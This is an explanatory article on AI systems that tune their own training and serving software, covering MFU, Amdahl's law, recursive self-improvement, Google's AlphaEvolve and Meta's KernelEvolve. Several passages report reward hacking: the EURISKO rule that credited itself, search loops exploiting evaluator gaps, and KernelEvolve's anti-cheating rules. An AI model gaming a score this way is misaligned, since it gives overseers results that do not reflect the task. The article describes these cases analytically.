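# AI systems that improve their own training and serving infrastructure

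## How AI models are trained and served, and what counts as recursive self-improvement

A large language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters, and a program that uses them to continue a text. Training adjusts the parameters until the continuations are good. Serving, also called inference, runs the finished model to answer users' requests. Both use accelerators, which are chips built for AI computation, such as Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs. Both also need a great deal of software. Small programs called kernels each carry out one operation on a chip, such as matrix multiplication. Other code splits a model across thousands of chips, and schedulers assign jobs to machines.

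Until recently, people wrote nearly all of this software. Language models now write and tune some of it. The *Technical primer* published in November 2026 by the AI Security Institute, a British government body, describes agents at AI companies that write and run code, repair research infrastructure and carry out experiments, while people still set the research priorities. An agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a code editor and a test runner. If an agent speeds up the software that trains its successor, it creates something like a loop, which people have long called recursive self-improvement. Whether the term fits depends on how much time the change saves and what the faster system can do next.

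### One training step

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a modern training system in unusual detail, including its failures. Beam is a language model with 501.3 billion parameters and uses 23.4 billion of them for each token (a word or piece of a word). The main phase of training took 21.9 days on 6,144 Nvidia GPUs.

Each training step begins with a program loading text that the company has already split into tokens. The program reads ahead from storage so that the next batch is ready when the chips finish the current one. In the forward pass, the chips run the tokens through the model's layers, mostly by multiplying matrices, and compare the predicted next tokens with the real ones. Beam's layers contain "experts", blocks of parameters that sit on different chips. Each token is processed by only some of them, so data has to travel between chips and back within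 a layer. A backward pass then calculates how each parameter should change, which takes about twice the arithmetic of the forward pass. Finally, the chips combine their results, update the parameters and start the next step.

Every stage loses time, much of it to moving data within a single chip. The computing cores can only work on numbers that have reached them from the chip's memory. *All About Rooflines*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model* by Jacob Austin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, reports that Nvidia's H100 can perform about 989 trillion operations per second but load only 3.35 trillion bytes per second from memory. The chip therefore has to perform roughly 300 operations on each byte it loads, or some of its cores stand idle. Large matrix multiplications do enough operations per byte, but many simpler operations do far fewer. The dot product of two long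 vectors, for example, involves half an operation per byte. According to the textbook's introduction, memory traffic can reduce a chip rated at 500 trillion operations per second to a tenth of that speed.

A kernel fixes the order in which data moves between memory and cores. When two kernels run one after the other, the first may write a result to memory and the second read it straight back. Combining them into a single kernel, which engineers call fusion, avoids this round trip. Reflection's team fused a number of Beam's operations.

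Communication between chips takes a further share. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts the overhead of exchanging parameters and their updates at about 10–15% on 64 GPUs. If engineers also split the layers into a pipeline of four stages, chips sit idle while the pipeline fills and empties. The guide puts this idle time at 15–25%. These figures are rough, and good software hides part of the overhead by sending one portion of data while the chip calculates with another. In Beam's case, this overlap failed at first because one kernel, which rescales numbers between layers, occupied so many of the chip's processing units that the communication programs could not run beside it. The team switched to another implementation of the same operation, which shortened each training step by 10%.

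Because the chips have to exchange results, a delay on one machine holds up the rest. The programming language Python pauses occasionally to clear unused memory, which could put Beam's machines out of step. Reflection's team turned off the automatic clearing and instead cleared memory on all machines at the same time, every 50 steps.

Training runs also break down. Beam's main training run recovered from interruptions 103 times. The median wait before the first new step was 9.7 minutes, and the median time to return to 90% of normal speed was 34 minutes. In 19 cases, the run crashed again before reaching that speed. Reflection's team measured goodput, the share of elapsed time spent on steps the final model kept, at 77.0%. That figure also reflects 1.7 days when the company used the cluster for other purposes.

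Scheduling also matters, because a job's speed depends on which machines it runs on. On a cluster of 512 GPUs, network congestion can make a job on randomly chosen machines run two to three times slower than one on neighbouring machines, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*. Reflection's scheduler gave the main job 64 of the 72 GPUs in each rack and used the other eight for less important work until they were needed to replace failed ones.

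### One user request

A router sends each request to a machine. The machine's chips process all the tokens of the user's text together and cache intermediate results for each one. They then produce the answer one token at a time, and each new token requires another pass through the model's parameters.

The second phase leaves far more of the chip's arithmetic capacity unused than the first. For a hypothetical model with 10 billion parameters at two bytes each, a single H100 takes about 6 milliseconds to read the 20 billion bytes from memory. The arithmetic for one token, a multiplication and an addition per parameter, takes about 0.02 milliseconds. With a single user, the cores would be idle more than 99% of the time. Processing many requests together reduces this waste, because each parameter is read from memory once and used for all of them. Memory reads and arithmetic take about the same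 time at around 300 simultaneous requests, ignoring the caches.

The caches soon matter too, because they share limited memory with the parameters and grow with every conversation. Reflection AI ran a large serving system to generate practice attempts for Beam's later training. The router sends each new attempt to the least busy healthy part of the system and keeps it there so that later turns can reuse the cache. The software caps the number of running requests to leave memory free. It also collects incoming texts and processes them in waves, because a long new text would otherwise interrupt answers already under way. Each of these settings involves a trade-off, and a person or a program has to choose it.

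### Throughput and MFU

Throughput is the amount of work a system does per second: tokens generated, or training examples processed. It's the number that decides the bill, but it is hard to compare between systems, since a small model on many chips will always process more tokens than a large model on few. Engineers therefore often report model FLOPs utilisation, or MFU, the share of the chips' peak arithmetic that goes into the model's own computation. ("FLOPs" are floating-point operations, the additions and multiplications that chips perform.) The measure goes back to a 2022 paper by Chowdhery and colleagues on Google's PaLM model, whose method *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023) adopts. In words:

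MFU = (tokens per second × operations per token) / (number of chips × peak operations per second of one chip)

Training takes about six operations per token for each parameter in use: two in the forward pass (a multiplication and an addition) and four in the backward pass. Serving needs only the forward pass, so it takes about two. *CCL-Bench 1.0* (2026), a benchmark for AI infrastructure, adds a term for attention, the part of the model that relates each token to earlier ones. That term grows with the length of the text.

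Suppose that 1,000 chips, each with a peak of 1,000 trillion operations per second, train a model of 10 billion parameters at 5 million tokens per second. Each token takes 60 billion operations, so the model's own arithmetic runs at 3 × 10^17 operations per second. This is 30% of the chips' combined peak of 10^18, so the model FLOPs utilization (MFU) is 30%. If a better kernel raises throughput to 5.5 million tokens per second, MFU rises to 33%.

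Beam reached an MFU of 21% in steady running and averaged 18% when the slow climbs after restarts are included. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends aiming above 40%, but the gap is not a reliable measure of how well Reflection's engineers did. Mixture-of-experts models move more data for the same arithmetic than models without experts. Reflection also calculates MFU differently, leaving out the attention arithmetic, which was only about 2% of the total in the main phase. In a later phase with texts of up to 512,000 tokens, MFU fell to 7.7%, but the omitted share was probably much larger, so some of the fall may come from the formula rather than from less efficient training. An MFU of 100% is also unrealistic, since an H100 usually achieves only 80–85% of its advertised peak by the textbook's estimate.

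MFU has one clear advantage over the utilisation figure that a GPU itself reports. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power* (2026) explains that a chip that spends its time moving data can look fully busy while its MFU drops. But MFU doesn't account for hours in which nothing runs. Before the last fifth of Beam's training steps, Reflection's team relaunched the run with fixes to alarms, checkpoints (saved copies from which a run can resume) and the detection of faulty hardware. Goodput rose from 73.2% to 92.3%, about a quarter more productive time per day. This compares two stretches of one run and is not a controlled test, but it suggests that routine repairs to a cluster can be worth more than an excellent kernel.

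### Amdahl's law

How much does the whole gain when one part gets faster? The standard answer is Amdahl's law, after the computer architect Gene Amdahl. If a part accounts for a fraction f of the run time and becomes s times as fast, then

overall speedup = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

If a kernel takes 10% of the run time and a new version is twice as fast, the total run time falls by 5%. The component speedup is 2, but the end-to-end speedup is only 1.053. Even if the new kernel took no time, the saving would be only 10%. By contrast, a 20% speedup of a part that takes half the run time saves about 8%.

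A component speedup is therefore hard to interpret without knowing f, which announcements of fast kernels often omit. Small savings can still be worthwhile. Five per cent of Beam's main training run would be a little over a day on 6,144 GPUs.

The formula also assumes that the parts run one after another, which is only partly true on modern hardware. If 80 milliseconds of communication run at the same time as 100 milliseconds of calculation, halving the communication saves nothing. How To Scale Your Model puts the total between the longer of the two times and their sum. The formula can also underestimate a saving. Beam's replacement kernel was faster and also let communication run alongside it, and the 10% saving includes both effects. Finding the actual saving therefore requires measuring the whole system.

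### Propose, test, keep

Most attempts to have AI improve such software use the same procedure. A language model receives code and a goal, such as making a kernel faster, and proposes a change. An ordinary program called an evaluator compiles the new version, runs it on test inputs, checks its output against a trusted version's and measures how long it takes. The system stores the best versions with their scores and shows some of them to the model, along with any error messages. The model then tries again, perhaps thousands of times. Google's AlphaEvolve is the best-known system of this type. People still define its problems and decide how to evaluate the results, according to a June 2026 explainer in Business Standard, an Indian newspaper.

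Kernels suit this procedure well. The existing kernel defines the correct output, so nobody has to judge a new version by eye. A test can take seconds and produces a single number, and a failed attempt does little harm because the old version stays in service. The Business Standard explainer quotes Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, as saying that in games, mathematics and coding, when a system proposes an idea, "you can validate it." A model can be wrong most of the time and still make progress, as long as the evaluator reliably catches the errors.

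It can be hard to check that a kernel is correct. Because computer arithmetic rounds, a kernel that adds the same numbers in a different order will give a slightly different result, so someone has to decide how large a difference is acceptable. A kernel that passes tests on some inputs or chips may fail on others. When Reflection's team moved to a new generation of Nvidia chips, it found a correctness problem in FlashAttention-4, an open-source attention kernel, for one matrix dimension, and changed the model's design partly to avoid it. A search that rewards speed will also tend to exploit any gap in the evaluator. This is a form of reward hacking, which means raising the measured score without doing the task the score was meant to measure.

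Other parts of the infrastructure take longer to test. To find out whether a new rule for detecting broken machines saves time, engineers need many breakdowns, which take days of running to accumulate; Reflection's goodput figure after the fixes covers 3.4 days. A search that needs thousands of trials can't wait that long for each one. It has to test new rules in a simulator or by replaying records of past workloads, so its results are only as reliable as the simulation.

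### From Good's machine to the present usage

The idea that machines might improve machines is old. Samuel Butler imagined in 1863 that machines would evolve to overtake people, and Alan Turing proposed in 1950 a "child machine" that could learn and modify itself, as Huxiu's *AI是如何一步步学着改进自己的？* (2026), a Chinese overview by Zhao Zhimin, recounts. The statistician I. J. Good made the classic argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human being in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design still better ones, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. His argument assumes a machine that already surpasses people at everything, so it leaves open what happens with one that is good only at a narrower task,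 such as writing kernels.

EURISKO, which Douglas Lenat completed in 1981, was an early attempt to build a self-improving system. It worked with rules of thumb and could rewrite those rules, including the ones that governed the rewriting. Lenat used it to help him win a national tournament of a space-battle game in 1981 and again in 1982. But one of its rules obtained a near-perfect score by adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever another rule found something. Zhao's overview treats this as a precursor of today's reward hacking.

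Eliezer Yudkowsky later restated Good's argument in economic terms in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. He argued that researchers should study the return on cognitive reinvestment, which is how much further a system improves when it puts its gains back into its own intelligence. More recent writers have moved away from the idea of a single mind that rewrites itself. *The Reality of Recursive Improvement* describes the mechanism as the gradual automation of research tasks, from reading the literature to designing experiments. *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* adds that this automation is unlikely to arrive as one recognisable event and in some sense has already begun.

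The term "recursive self-improvement" is currently used loosely. The AI Security Institute reserves it for AI research that needs no human intervention, whereas Business Standard applies it to any process in which an AI system helps build a better version, which then helps build a still better one. For work on training and serving software, the most useful definition lies between these two. It requires that an AI system improve itself and that the improved system be better at making the next improvement. Huxiu's *递归自我改进* (2026), a second Chinese overview, uses a similar definition and contrasts it with ordinary optimisation, in which AI improves something external without changing itself.

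### Three tests

By that definition, the questions to ask about any reported case are whether the change affects the system that trains or runs the model, whether it stays in use, and whether the improved system is better at making the next improvement.

The requirement that a system improve its own machinery excludes much useful work. Speeding up a company's payroll software, for example, doesn't improve the model's own training or serving. Writing a faster kernel for the operations that the model itself runs on does qualify.

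A change stays in use if engineers adopt it and later training runs or users' requests depend on it. A benchmark record doesn't meet this condition. Neither does a better answer that a model reached by thinking for longer, because the next conversation starts from the same model.

It is much harder to establish whether the improved system is better at making further improvements. Suppose a model writes a kernel that saves 5% of training time. The company can now train the next model a little sooner, or a little longer for the same money. This helps the next round as a small discount on chips would, but it doesn't show that the next model will write better kernels. If the next model does write better kernels, the cause may be new data, more chips or new ideas from human researchers. A fair test would give the old and new systems the same problems, evaluator and budget, and compare the improvements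 they find. To attribute a difference to the loop, the two systems should differ only in what the loop changed. In his overview, Zhao uses "ignition" to mean that a system has become better at improving, and he judged in September 2026 that there was not enough public evidence of it. Even ignition wouldn't guarantee an explosion, because in his account improvement amplifies itself only if the feedback outweighs the growing difficulty of the research and the lengthening of each cycle.

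AI systems that improve their own training and serving infrastructure automate only part of AI research. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), the report of an expert workshop at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, divides AI research into four levels. The lowest is engineering, which includes debugging, performance optimisation and managing computing clusters. The higher levels are, in ascending order, running experiments, proposing them, and choosing a direction for the research as a whole. Work on kernels and schedulers belongs to the lowest level, though a hard engineering problem can demand more skill than a simple experiment.

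Amdahl's law applies to the ladder too. If writing code takes 40% of the time between an idea and a result (an invented figure), AI that does it instantly makes research only 1.67 times as fast. Toner and colleagues present this as one of several models of the future, and the participants at their workshop did not agree on which to believe. Some expected the remaining bottlenecks to fall as the systems improved. Others thought that the tasks now being automated are unusually easy to specify and check, so fast progress on them is weak evidence about the rest. Kernel tuning is among the easiest research tasks to check. In another scenario, AI takes over more and more of the research, but its results are too small to drive the next round, and capabilities level off early. Automation and compounding can therefore occur separately. A laboratory could hand over nearly all its research to AI and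 stall, or it could see each round of improvement strengthen the next while people still chose every problem.

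## Google: AlphaEvolve and the systems that train and run Gemini

In May 2025, Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, a system that uses Google's Gemini models to propose changes to code. Google was already using some of the results in its own operations, and one of them had cut Gemini's training time by 1%. The white paper, *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ et al., 2025), describes the method and four applications to Google's infrastructure. Google made all the measurements itself.

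### Earlier systems

Google had used AI on similar problems before. AlphaTensor, which DeepMind presented in 2022, searched for ways to multiply matrices with fewer multiplications. It used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from a reward. For 4×4 matrices, it improved on known methods only in binary arithmetic, according to Google DeepMind's announcement of the newer system, *AlphaEvolve* (2025). According to *Some comments on AlphaEvolve* (2025), by the computer scientist Ernest Davis, DeepMind later conceded that AlphaTensor was a dead end because the team could not extend it to other problems.

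AlphaChip, which Google researchers described in *Nature* in 2021, applies reinforcement learning to chip layout, and Google has used it for several generations of TPU. Outside researchers dispute that it beats conventional layout software. Its developers reply that the critics ran it without the pre-training it needs.

AlphaEvolve descends more directly from FunSearch, a 2023 DeepMind system in which a language model rewrote a single function of 10 to 20 lines, using millions of attempts. AlphaEvolve can change hundreds of lines across a whole file and needs only thousands of attempts, which Davis, who is otherwise sceptical, calls a remarkable improvement.

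### How AlphaEvolve works

An engineer supplies a description of the problem, a first program and an evaluator. Special comments in the code mark the only blocks that AlphaEvolve may change. The first program can be crude, but it has to run. The evaluator returns one or more scores, where higher is better.

AlphaEvolve stores the promising programs it finds in a database, together with their scores. In each round, it draws one program to improve, called the parent, and several others as inspiration. A component called the prompt sampler then combines the parent, the other programs, their results and instructions on how to propose a change into a long prompt for the language model. The engineer can add equations, code or research papers. To vary the prompts, the sampler can also swap in alternative wordings at random, and a language model can suggest new instructions, which evolve in a separate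 database.

Two Gemini models answer the prompts. In the version that Novikov and colleagues describe, Gemini 2.0 Flash, a small, fast model, produced many proposals, and the stronger Gemini 2.0 Pro contributed occasional better ones. The models usually return edits instead of whole programs. Each edit contains a passage of the current code and its replacement. AlphaEvolve applies the edits to the parent to produce a new program.

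The evaluator then runs this program, often in stages. A quick test on a small case removes broken programs, and only those that do well move on to harder tests that use more computing. A single evaluation can use about 100 hours of computing, so AlphaEvolve spreads the work over many machines and starts on new candidates before earlier ones finish.

Finally, if the new program works and scores well enough, it goes into the database. The search could get stuck on small variations of one idea if the highest scorer were always the next parent, so AlphaEvolve borrows from two older methods of evolutionary computing. One divides the programs into separate populations, or islands. The other, MAP-Elites, keeps the best program of each type, so that a short program can survive even if a longer one scores higher. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), which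 applies the system to encryption code for Google's chips, gives program length and code complexity as examples of the traits that preserve this variety. Improvements often build on one another. A matrix-multiplication search in the white paper needed 15 successive changes to reach its result.

Google calls AlphaEvolve an agent. Davis rejects the label and compares the system to a desk calculator. He has a point about control, since a fixed program runs the loop and the Gemini models only respond to the prompts it sends them.

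### Scheduling jobs in Google's data centres

Borg schedules jobs in Google's data centres. Each job needs a certain amount of processor capacity and memory. If a machine runs out of memory while half its cores are free, those cores are stranded, because no further job fits. Borg tries to avoid this with a rule that scores each machine that could take a waiting job. The job goes to the highest-scoring machine, subject to some other objectives.

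AlphaEvolve started from the rule that Borg was using and arrived at a very short replacement. Let c be the job's processor requirement divided by the machine's free processor capacity, and m the same ratio for memory. Then

score = −(c + m + m/c + c/m)

The first two terms favour machines with plenty of free cores and memory. The last two add up to 2 when c and m are equal and to more when they differ, so they favour machines on which the job would take equal fractions of the free cores and free memory. Suppose a job needs 4 cores and 16 gigabytes of memory. A machine with 8 cores and 32 gigabytes free scores −3. A machine with 16 cores and 20 gigabytes free scores about −4.6, and putting the job there would leave 12 cores with only 4 gigabytes.

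The team scored candidate rules in a simulator, using records of past workloads and capacity, then tested the chosen rule on recent data that the search had not used. The rule outperformed the one in production, and Google introduced it across its whole fleet. Measurements after the change matched the simulator's results. On average, the new rule recovers 0.7% of Google's computing resources that would otherwise be stranded. A bad rule could have wasted capacity but could not have put a job on a machine that was too small, because Borg filters out unsuitable machines before the rule ranks the rest. The team chose AlphaEvolve's rule over a system based on deep reinforcement learning because the rule performed better and engineers could read it, predict its behaviour and debug it.

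This is the best-supported of the four results, since Google compared the new rule with a working one and checked the gain in production. It is less directly connected to Gemini, because the rule covers processors and memory, not accelerators, and Borg runs many jobs besides AI. The 0.7% therefore doesn't mean 0.7% more TPU time for training. By May 2025 the rule had been in use for over a year, so an early version of AlphaEvolve found it before Google released Gemini 2.0.

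### The Gemini kernel: from 23% to 1%

The kernel result applies directly to Gemini's training. Large matrices don't fit into the small, fast memory next to a chip's computing cores, so a matrix-multiplication kernel cuts them into tiles and works on a few at a time. Tile size determines how often the chip loads the same numbers. To multiply two matrices with 8,192 rows and columns each, the chip loads each input number 64 times if the output tiles are 128 by 128. If they are 512 by 512, it loads each number only 16 times, but each output tile takes up 16 times as much fast memory. The best tile size depends on the shape of the matrices, the chip and the other operations fused into the kernel.

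Engineers at Google could choose the kernel's tile sizes by having a program try many sizes for each matrix shape, which interrupted research whenever a shape changed, or by writing a general rule by hand, which took a lot of time and expertise. AlphaEvolve searched for a better general rule. The team collected the matrix shapes that the kernel's users worked with. It used half of them during the search, measuring running times on real TPUs, and held back the other half to test whether the rule worked on new shapes. The search could change only how the kernel divided the work, not the mathematical operation, so the team did not have to check a new multiplication method for errors.

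The new rule gave an average speedup of 23% over the one that experts had written. Novikov and colleagues report a "corresponding" reduction of 1% in Gemini's overall training time. Google put the rule into production.

The two percentages give an estimate of the kernel's original share of training time. If the kernel runs 1.23 times as fast, it takes 1/1.23, or 81.3%, of its former time, a saving of 18.7%. For that saving to shorten training by 1%, the kernel's original share must have been 0.01/0.187, or about 5.3%. If "23%" instead means that the kernel's time fell by 23%, its share was 0.01/0.23, or about 4.3%.

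The white paper never defines "speedup", but 5.3% is the better estimate because engineers normally use the word for a ratio of speeds, and nothing in the paper departs from that usage. The lower figure is still possible, since the search aimed to minimise running time. The rounding of the 1% adds more uncertainty than the definition does. A true saving of anywhere from 0.5% to 1.5% would round to 1%, so the kernel's share could have been as low as 2.7% or as high as 8%. The 23% is also an average over different shapes, and Novikov and colleagues don't explain whether they weighted the shapes by how much training time each one takes, or whether they timed the 1% on a full training run or calculated it.

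Under any of these readings, Amdahl's law implies that speeding up the same kernel again would save little training time. If the kernel originally took 5.3% of training time, the faster version takes about 4.4% of the shortened time. A further 23% speedup would save only about 0.8%, and a kernel that took no time at all would save 4.4%. For larger savings, AlphaEvolve would have to improve other parts of the training system.

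The time AlphaEvolve saved engineers may be worth more than the 1%. According to the white paper, it reduced several months of work on a kernel to days of automated experiments, although Google DeepMind wrote "weeks" instead of months in its announcement the same month. New chips and model designs keep creating tuning problems, and a company that can solve them in days can try designs it would otherwise skip. Google hasn't published a measurement of that effect.

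The same white paper reports a more famous result but does not link it to the 1%. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two four-by-four matrices with 48 multiplications, one fewer than a method based on Volker Strassen's 1969 work. The new method uses complex numbers, and Davis points out that multiplying two complex numbers takes three ordinary multiplications. He calculates that the method could need anywhere from 50 to 144 ordinary multiplications for matrices of ordinary numbers, so he doubts that it has much practical value.

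### The attention kernel and the TPU circuit

For its third application, the team tried to speed up an attention kernel in a model that Google runs on GPUs to answer users' requests. Novikov and colleagues don't name the model. AlphaEvolve edited an intermediate version of the code, which a compiler generates on the way to machine instructions, rather than the code that engineers had written. People rarely edit this intermediate code because it is hard to read and the compiler has already optimised it heavily.

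An edit here could easily have introduced an error, so the evaluator compared each version's output with the original's on random inputs during the search. Human experts then confirmed that the final version was correct for all possible inputs. The white paper reports a 32% speedup of the attention kernel and a 15% speedup of the code that prepares its inputs and processes its outputs. Google DeepMind's announcement gives the kernel speedup as "up to" 32.5%.

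Neither document reports that Google put this code into service, and the announcement mentions only "future savings in compute and energy". The end-to-end gain from the 32% kernel speedup is also unclear without attention's actual share of serving time. If that share were a fifth (an invented figure), a kernel 1.32 times as fast would shorten the total by about 5%.

For the last of the four results, Google asked AlphaEvolve to reduce the area and power consumption of an arithmetic circuit in the TPU's matrix-multiplication unit. AlphaEvolve worked from a description of the circuit in Verilog, a language that chip designers use, and removed some unnecessary bits. Google's chip designers checked the change, and the company included it in an upcoming TPU.

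Unlike the announcement, the white paper mentions that the software that turns Verilog into a physical circuit also found this improvement independently. The finished chip might therefore have been just as good without AlphaEvolve. Novikov and colleagues present the result mainly as evidence that AlphaEvolve can work on chip designs at an early stage, and they report no saving in area or power. Google had put two of the four results into production by May 2025, and only the kernel came with a figure for its effect on Gemini's training.

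### What Google added in 2026

A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) described the system as a core component of Google's infrastructure and reported new results. AlphaEvolve changed how Spanner, one of Google's large databases, merges its stored files. Such a database may write several bytes to disk for every byte a user writes, because it reorganises its data, and the change reduced this ratio by 20%. AlphaEvolve also suggested compiler strategies that reduced the storage space software takes up by nearly 9%. In two days, it found better rules for deciding which data to keep in a cache, a job that had taken people months.

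These are improvements to infrastructure, but the post doesn't connect them to the training or serving of Gemini. It also omits the size of the caching gain and any overall saving in cost or computing time. The value of a 20% cut in Spanner's extra writes, for example, depends on how much of the database's cost comes from writing.

The post's claims about chip design go further than its evidence. Google now uses AlphaEvolve as a regular tool in designing TPUs, and Jeff Dean, the company's chief scientist, says one of AlphaEvolve's circuit designs was so counterintuitive yet efficient that it went straight into the next generation of chips. The post gives no figures for area, power or speed, and does not make clear whether this is the circuit from 2025 that the design software had also simplified.

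The post also gives no new number for Gemini's training. *AlphaEvolve on Google Cloud* (Vuskovic and Nawalgaria, 2025), published when Google began offering AlphaEvolve to selected cloud customers in December 2025, repeated the 0.7%, 23% and 1% figures from May. Google may have made further gains and kept them secret, since training efficiency is commercially valuable, but the public evidence that Gemini has sped up its own training still comes from one kernel.

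Some customers report much larger effects. According to Google DeepMind's 2026 post, the payments company Klarna doubled the training speed of one of its largest models, and the software company Schrödinger made the training and use of its models of atomic forces about four times as fast. This is probably because Google's specialists had already tuned the Gemini kernel for years, while other companies' code had more room for improvement, but this is a guess, since the post doesn't describe the customers' starting points. Google opened AlphaEvolve to all its cloud customers in July 2026 (Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, 2026, *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud*). Outsiders can therefore test the tool, but they can't repeat the tests on Google's data centres or on Gemini's training code.

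In October 2024, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code and that engineers then reviewed it. That figure combines routine code with critical kernels, and it doesn't measure whether the new code makes training or serving faster.

### How far the loop closes

The kernel passes two of the tests for recursive self-improvement because it is part of the system that trains Gemini and it stayed in use. It is less clear whether the kernel made the next round of improvement any better. Novikov and colleagues wrote that the gains were "moderate" and that each cycle of feedback into the next version of AlphaEvolve took months.

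Experiments by Novikov and colleagues support one link in the chain, that a better Gemini should make a better AlphaEvolve. AlphaEvolve did worse at finding faster ways to multiply matrices when it could use only a small language model than when it could use a mixture of small and large ones. The experiment didn't test whether a Gemini that had benefited from AlphaEvolve's kernel did better than one that hadn't, and a 1% saving in training time would probably make too little difference to detect. In the white paper, Novikov and colleagues also propose a more direct route, which is to train the next Gemini to reproduce what the current one achieves with AlphaEvolve's help.

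People also did much of the work. They decided that the kernel was worth improving, limited the search to the choice of tiles, gathered the matrix shapes and set running time as the goal. For the scheduling application alone, the white paper's acknowledgements name five joint leads. Davis asked Google to publish how many hours of human work, how many attempts and how much computing the results took, including the failures. Without those numbers, it is hard to tell how much of each gain came from the search and how much from the engineers who set it up.

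Evidence from mathematics suggests that using AlphaEvolve can require a lot of human work. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people who used it on mathematical problems, found that experts spent many months working out which constraints and scores would lead it to valid solutions. They often discovered what they had left out only after seeing the first results. A kernel engineer has an easier task because running time is an obvious goal, but someone still has to notice the problem and express it in a form that a program can score.

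In November 2026, Google claimed to have handed some of these decisions to AI agents as well. Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, said on the company's podcast that agents controlled part of the computing capacity set aside for Gemini. According to GoogleWatchBlog's *Gemini entwickelt sich jetzt selbst* (2026), a German account of the podcast, the agents test hypotheses, build and train trial models, and evaluate the results in parts of the research process. Google intends to increase their share. Faisal (2026) writes in *Google DeepMind Just Handed AI Agents the Keys to Its Own Compute* that the agents also decide which experiments to run and manage the budget for them. That would be a larger role than AlphaEvolve's and would extend into the parts of AI research that Toner and colleagues rank above engineering. Google has not disclosed how much computing capacity the agents control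 or which experiments they choose.

On the podcast, as Faisal reports, Kavukcuoglu described full recursive self-improvement as still far away. But in an interview with the *Financial Times* at the end of the month, he credited advances in recursive self-improvement with speeding up Gemini's development and improving its performance, according to Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief*. The two statements are compatible if he used the term in the interview for any AI help with building AI, and on the podcast for a process that no longer needs people. In the interview, he also said that Google would keep human oversight because of concern about losing control of more capable systems.

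He gave no estimate of how much the models contributed, as the Hong Kong technology site unwire.hk notes in *AI 自我改進帶動 Gemini 能力躍升 Google DeepMind 主管稱仍須保留人類監督* (2026). Other factors may also explain Gemini's progress. Kavukcuoglu pointed to Google's research, computing infrastructure and custom chips, and Business Standard's *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI* reports that Google's parent company, Alphabet, is expected to spend about $205 billion on AI infrastructure and related projects in 2026. With that much new hardware arriving in the same year, even a large contribution from the agents would be hard to detect in the quality of the finished models.

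## Meta: KernelEvolve and code for many kinds of chip

Google used AlphaEvolve to improve a kernel that its engineers had already tuned for its own chips. Meta needs thousands of kernels for several kinds of chip, and many of them don't exist yet. Its KernelEvolve system uses language models to write and tune kernels for Nvidia and AMD GPUs, CPUs, and MTIA, Meta's own accelerator. Most of the documented kernels are for models that choose which ads people see.

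*KernelEvolve* (Liao, Liu and colleagues at Meta, 2025) describes the system and its results on individual kernels. Meta's 2026 engineering post, *KernelEvolve*, adds figures for whole models. Meta made all the measurements itself.

### Missing kernels

Meta's advertising system uses more than 1,500 distinct models. Lighter models cut millions of candidate ads down to thousands, and heavier ones score the last few hundred. Each model consists of many operations, and each operation needs a kernel for every kind of chip it might run on. A kernel that is fast on one chip may be slow or fail on another. Liao, Liu and colleagues estimate that an expert needs two to eight weeks to write and tune a kernel for one platform, and new hardware arrives every 12 to 18 months.

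Chip makers supply fast kernels for common operations such as matrix multiplication. But Meta's ads models also use over 200 operations that prepare data, for example by shortening a user's history or converting the ID of a page into a position in a table. These operations involve little arithmetic, but if an accelerator lacks a kernel for even one of them, a model that uses it can't run entirely on that accelerator. The CPUs in the accelerator's server are too weak to take over, so Meta has to send the work to separate CPU servers, rewrite the model or wait until someone writes the kernel.

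Preparing data on separate CPU servers is slow. For one production model on MTIA, 99% of requests finished within 61 milliseconds when the program sending the request prepared the data itself, and within 97 milliseconds when a separate group of CPU servers did. Ads serving allows less than 100 milliseconds. Neither arrangement prepares the data on MTIA, so the comparison shows the delay added by the extra servers, not the gain from a new kernel.

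The MapId operation, which replaces long ID numbers with small consecutive ones, shows how such gaps arise. PyTorch, the framework in which Meta writes its models, builds MapId from simpler operations, and an older MTIA chip, v2i, lacked five of them. KernelEvolve wrote a single kernel that performs all of MapId on the chip. A speedup figure understates the value of such a kernel if the alternative is not to use the chip at all. But the *KernelEvolve* paper doesn't report how many models moved to MTIA for this reason, so it is hard to tell how often a generated kernel made the move possible.

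### How KernelEvolve works

An engineer specifies an operation, a chip and a performance goal. A language model then writes several first versions of the kernel, usually in Triton, a kernel programming language that works on Nvidia, AMD and MTIA chips. Meta can use outside models (the paper names Claude 4.5 and GPT-5) or its own Llama and CWM models.

As in AlphaEvolve, a program runs the search and calls the language model for each new attempt. KernelEvolve arranges the attempts in a tree, where each new version branches off an earlier one. A version's score is its speedup over the PyTorch code, so a score of 2 means it runs twice as fast. Versions that crash or give wrong results score zero. The simplest search strategy always continues from the best version so far, while Monte Carlo tree search also spends some attempts on branches it has explored little. The prompt may include the history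 of the version being changed, the results of related versions, or neither. Leaving both out can help when the search has stopped making progress.

MTIA is especially hard for language models because Meta keeps its design private and they have seen hardly any code for it. Without help, they write code suited to GPUs, which fails to compile on MTIA or gives wrong results. KernelEvolve therefore has a knowledge base of at least 100 documents on chips, debugging and optimisation. The system retrieves the pages on the chip's memory if a kernel spends its time waiting for memory, or the language reference if the compiler rejects an MTIA command. The model reads the retrieved documents before its next attempt, without any change to its parameters. Engineers still have to collect and organise the documents for each new chip.

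The knowledge base also contains rules against cheating. For example, a kernel may not simply call a ready-made library, because that could earn a good score without producing a new kernel.

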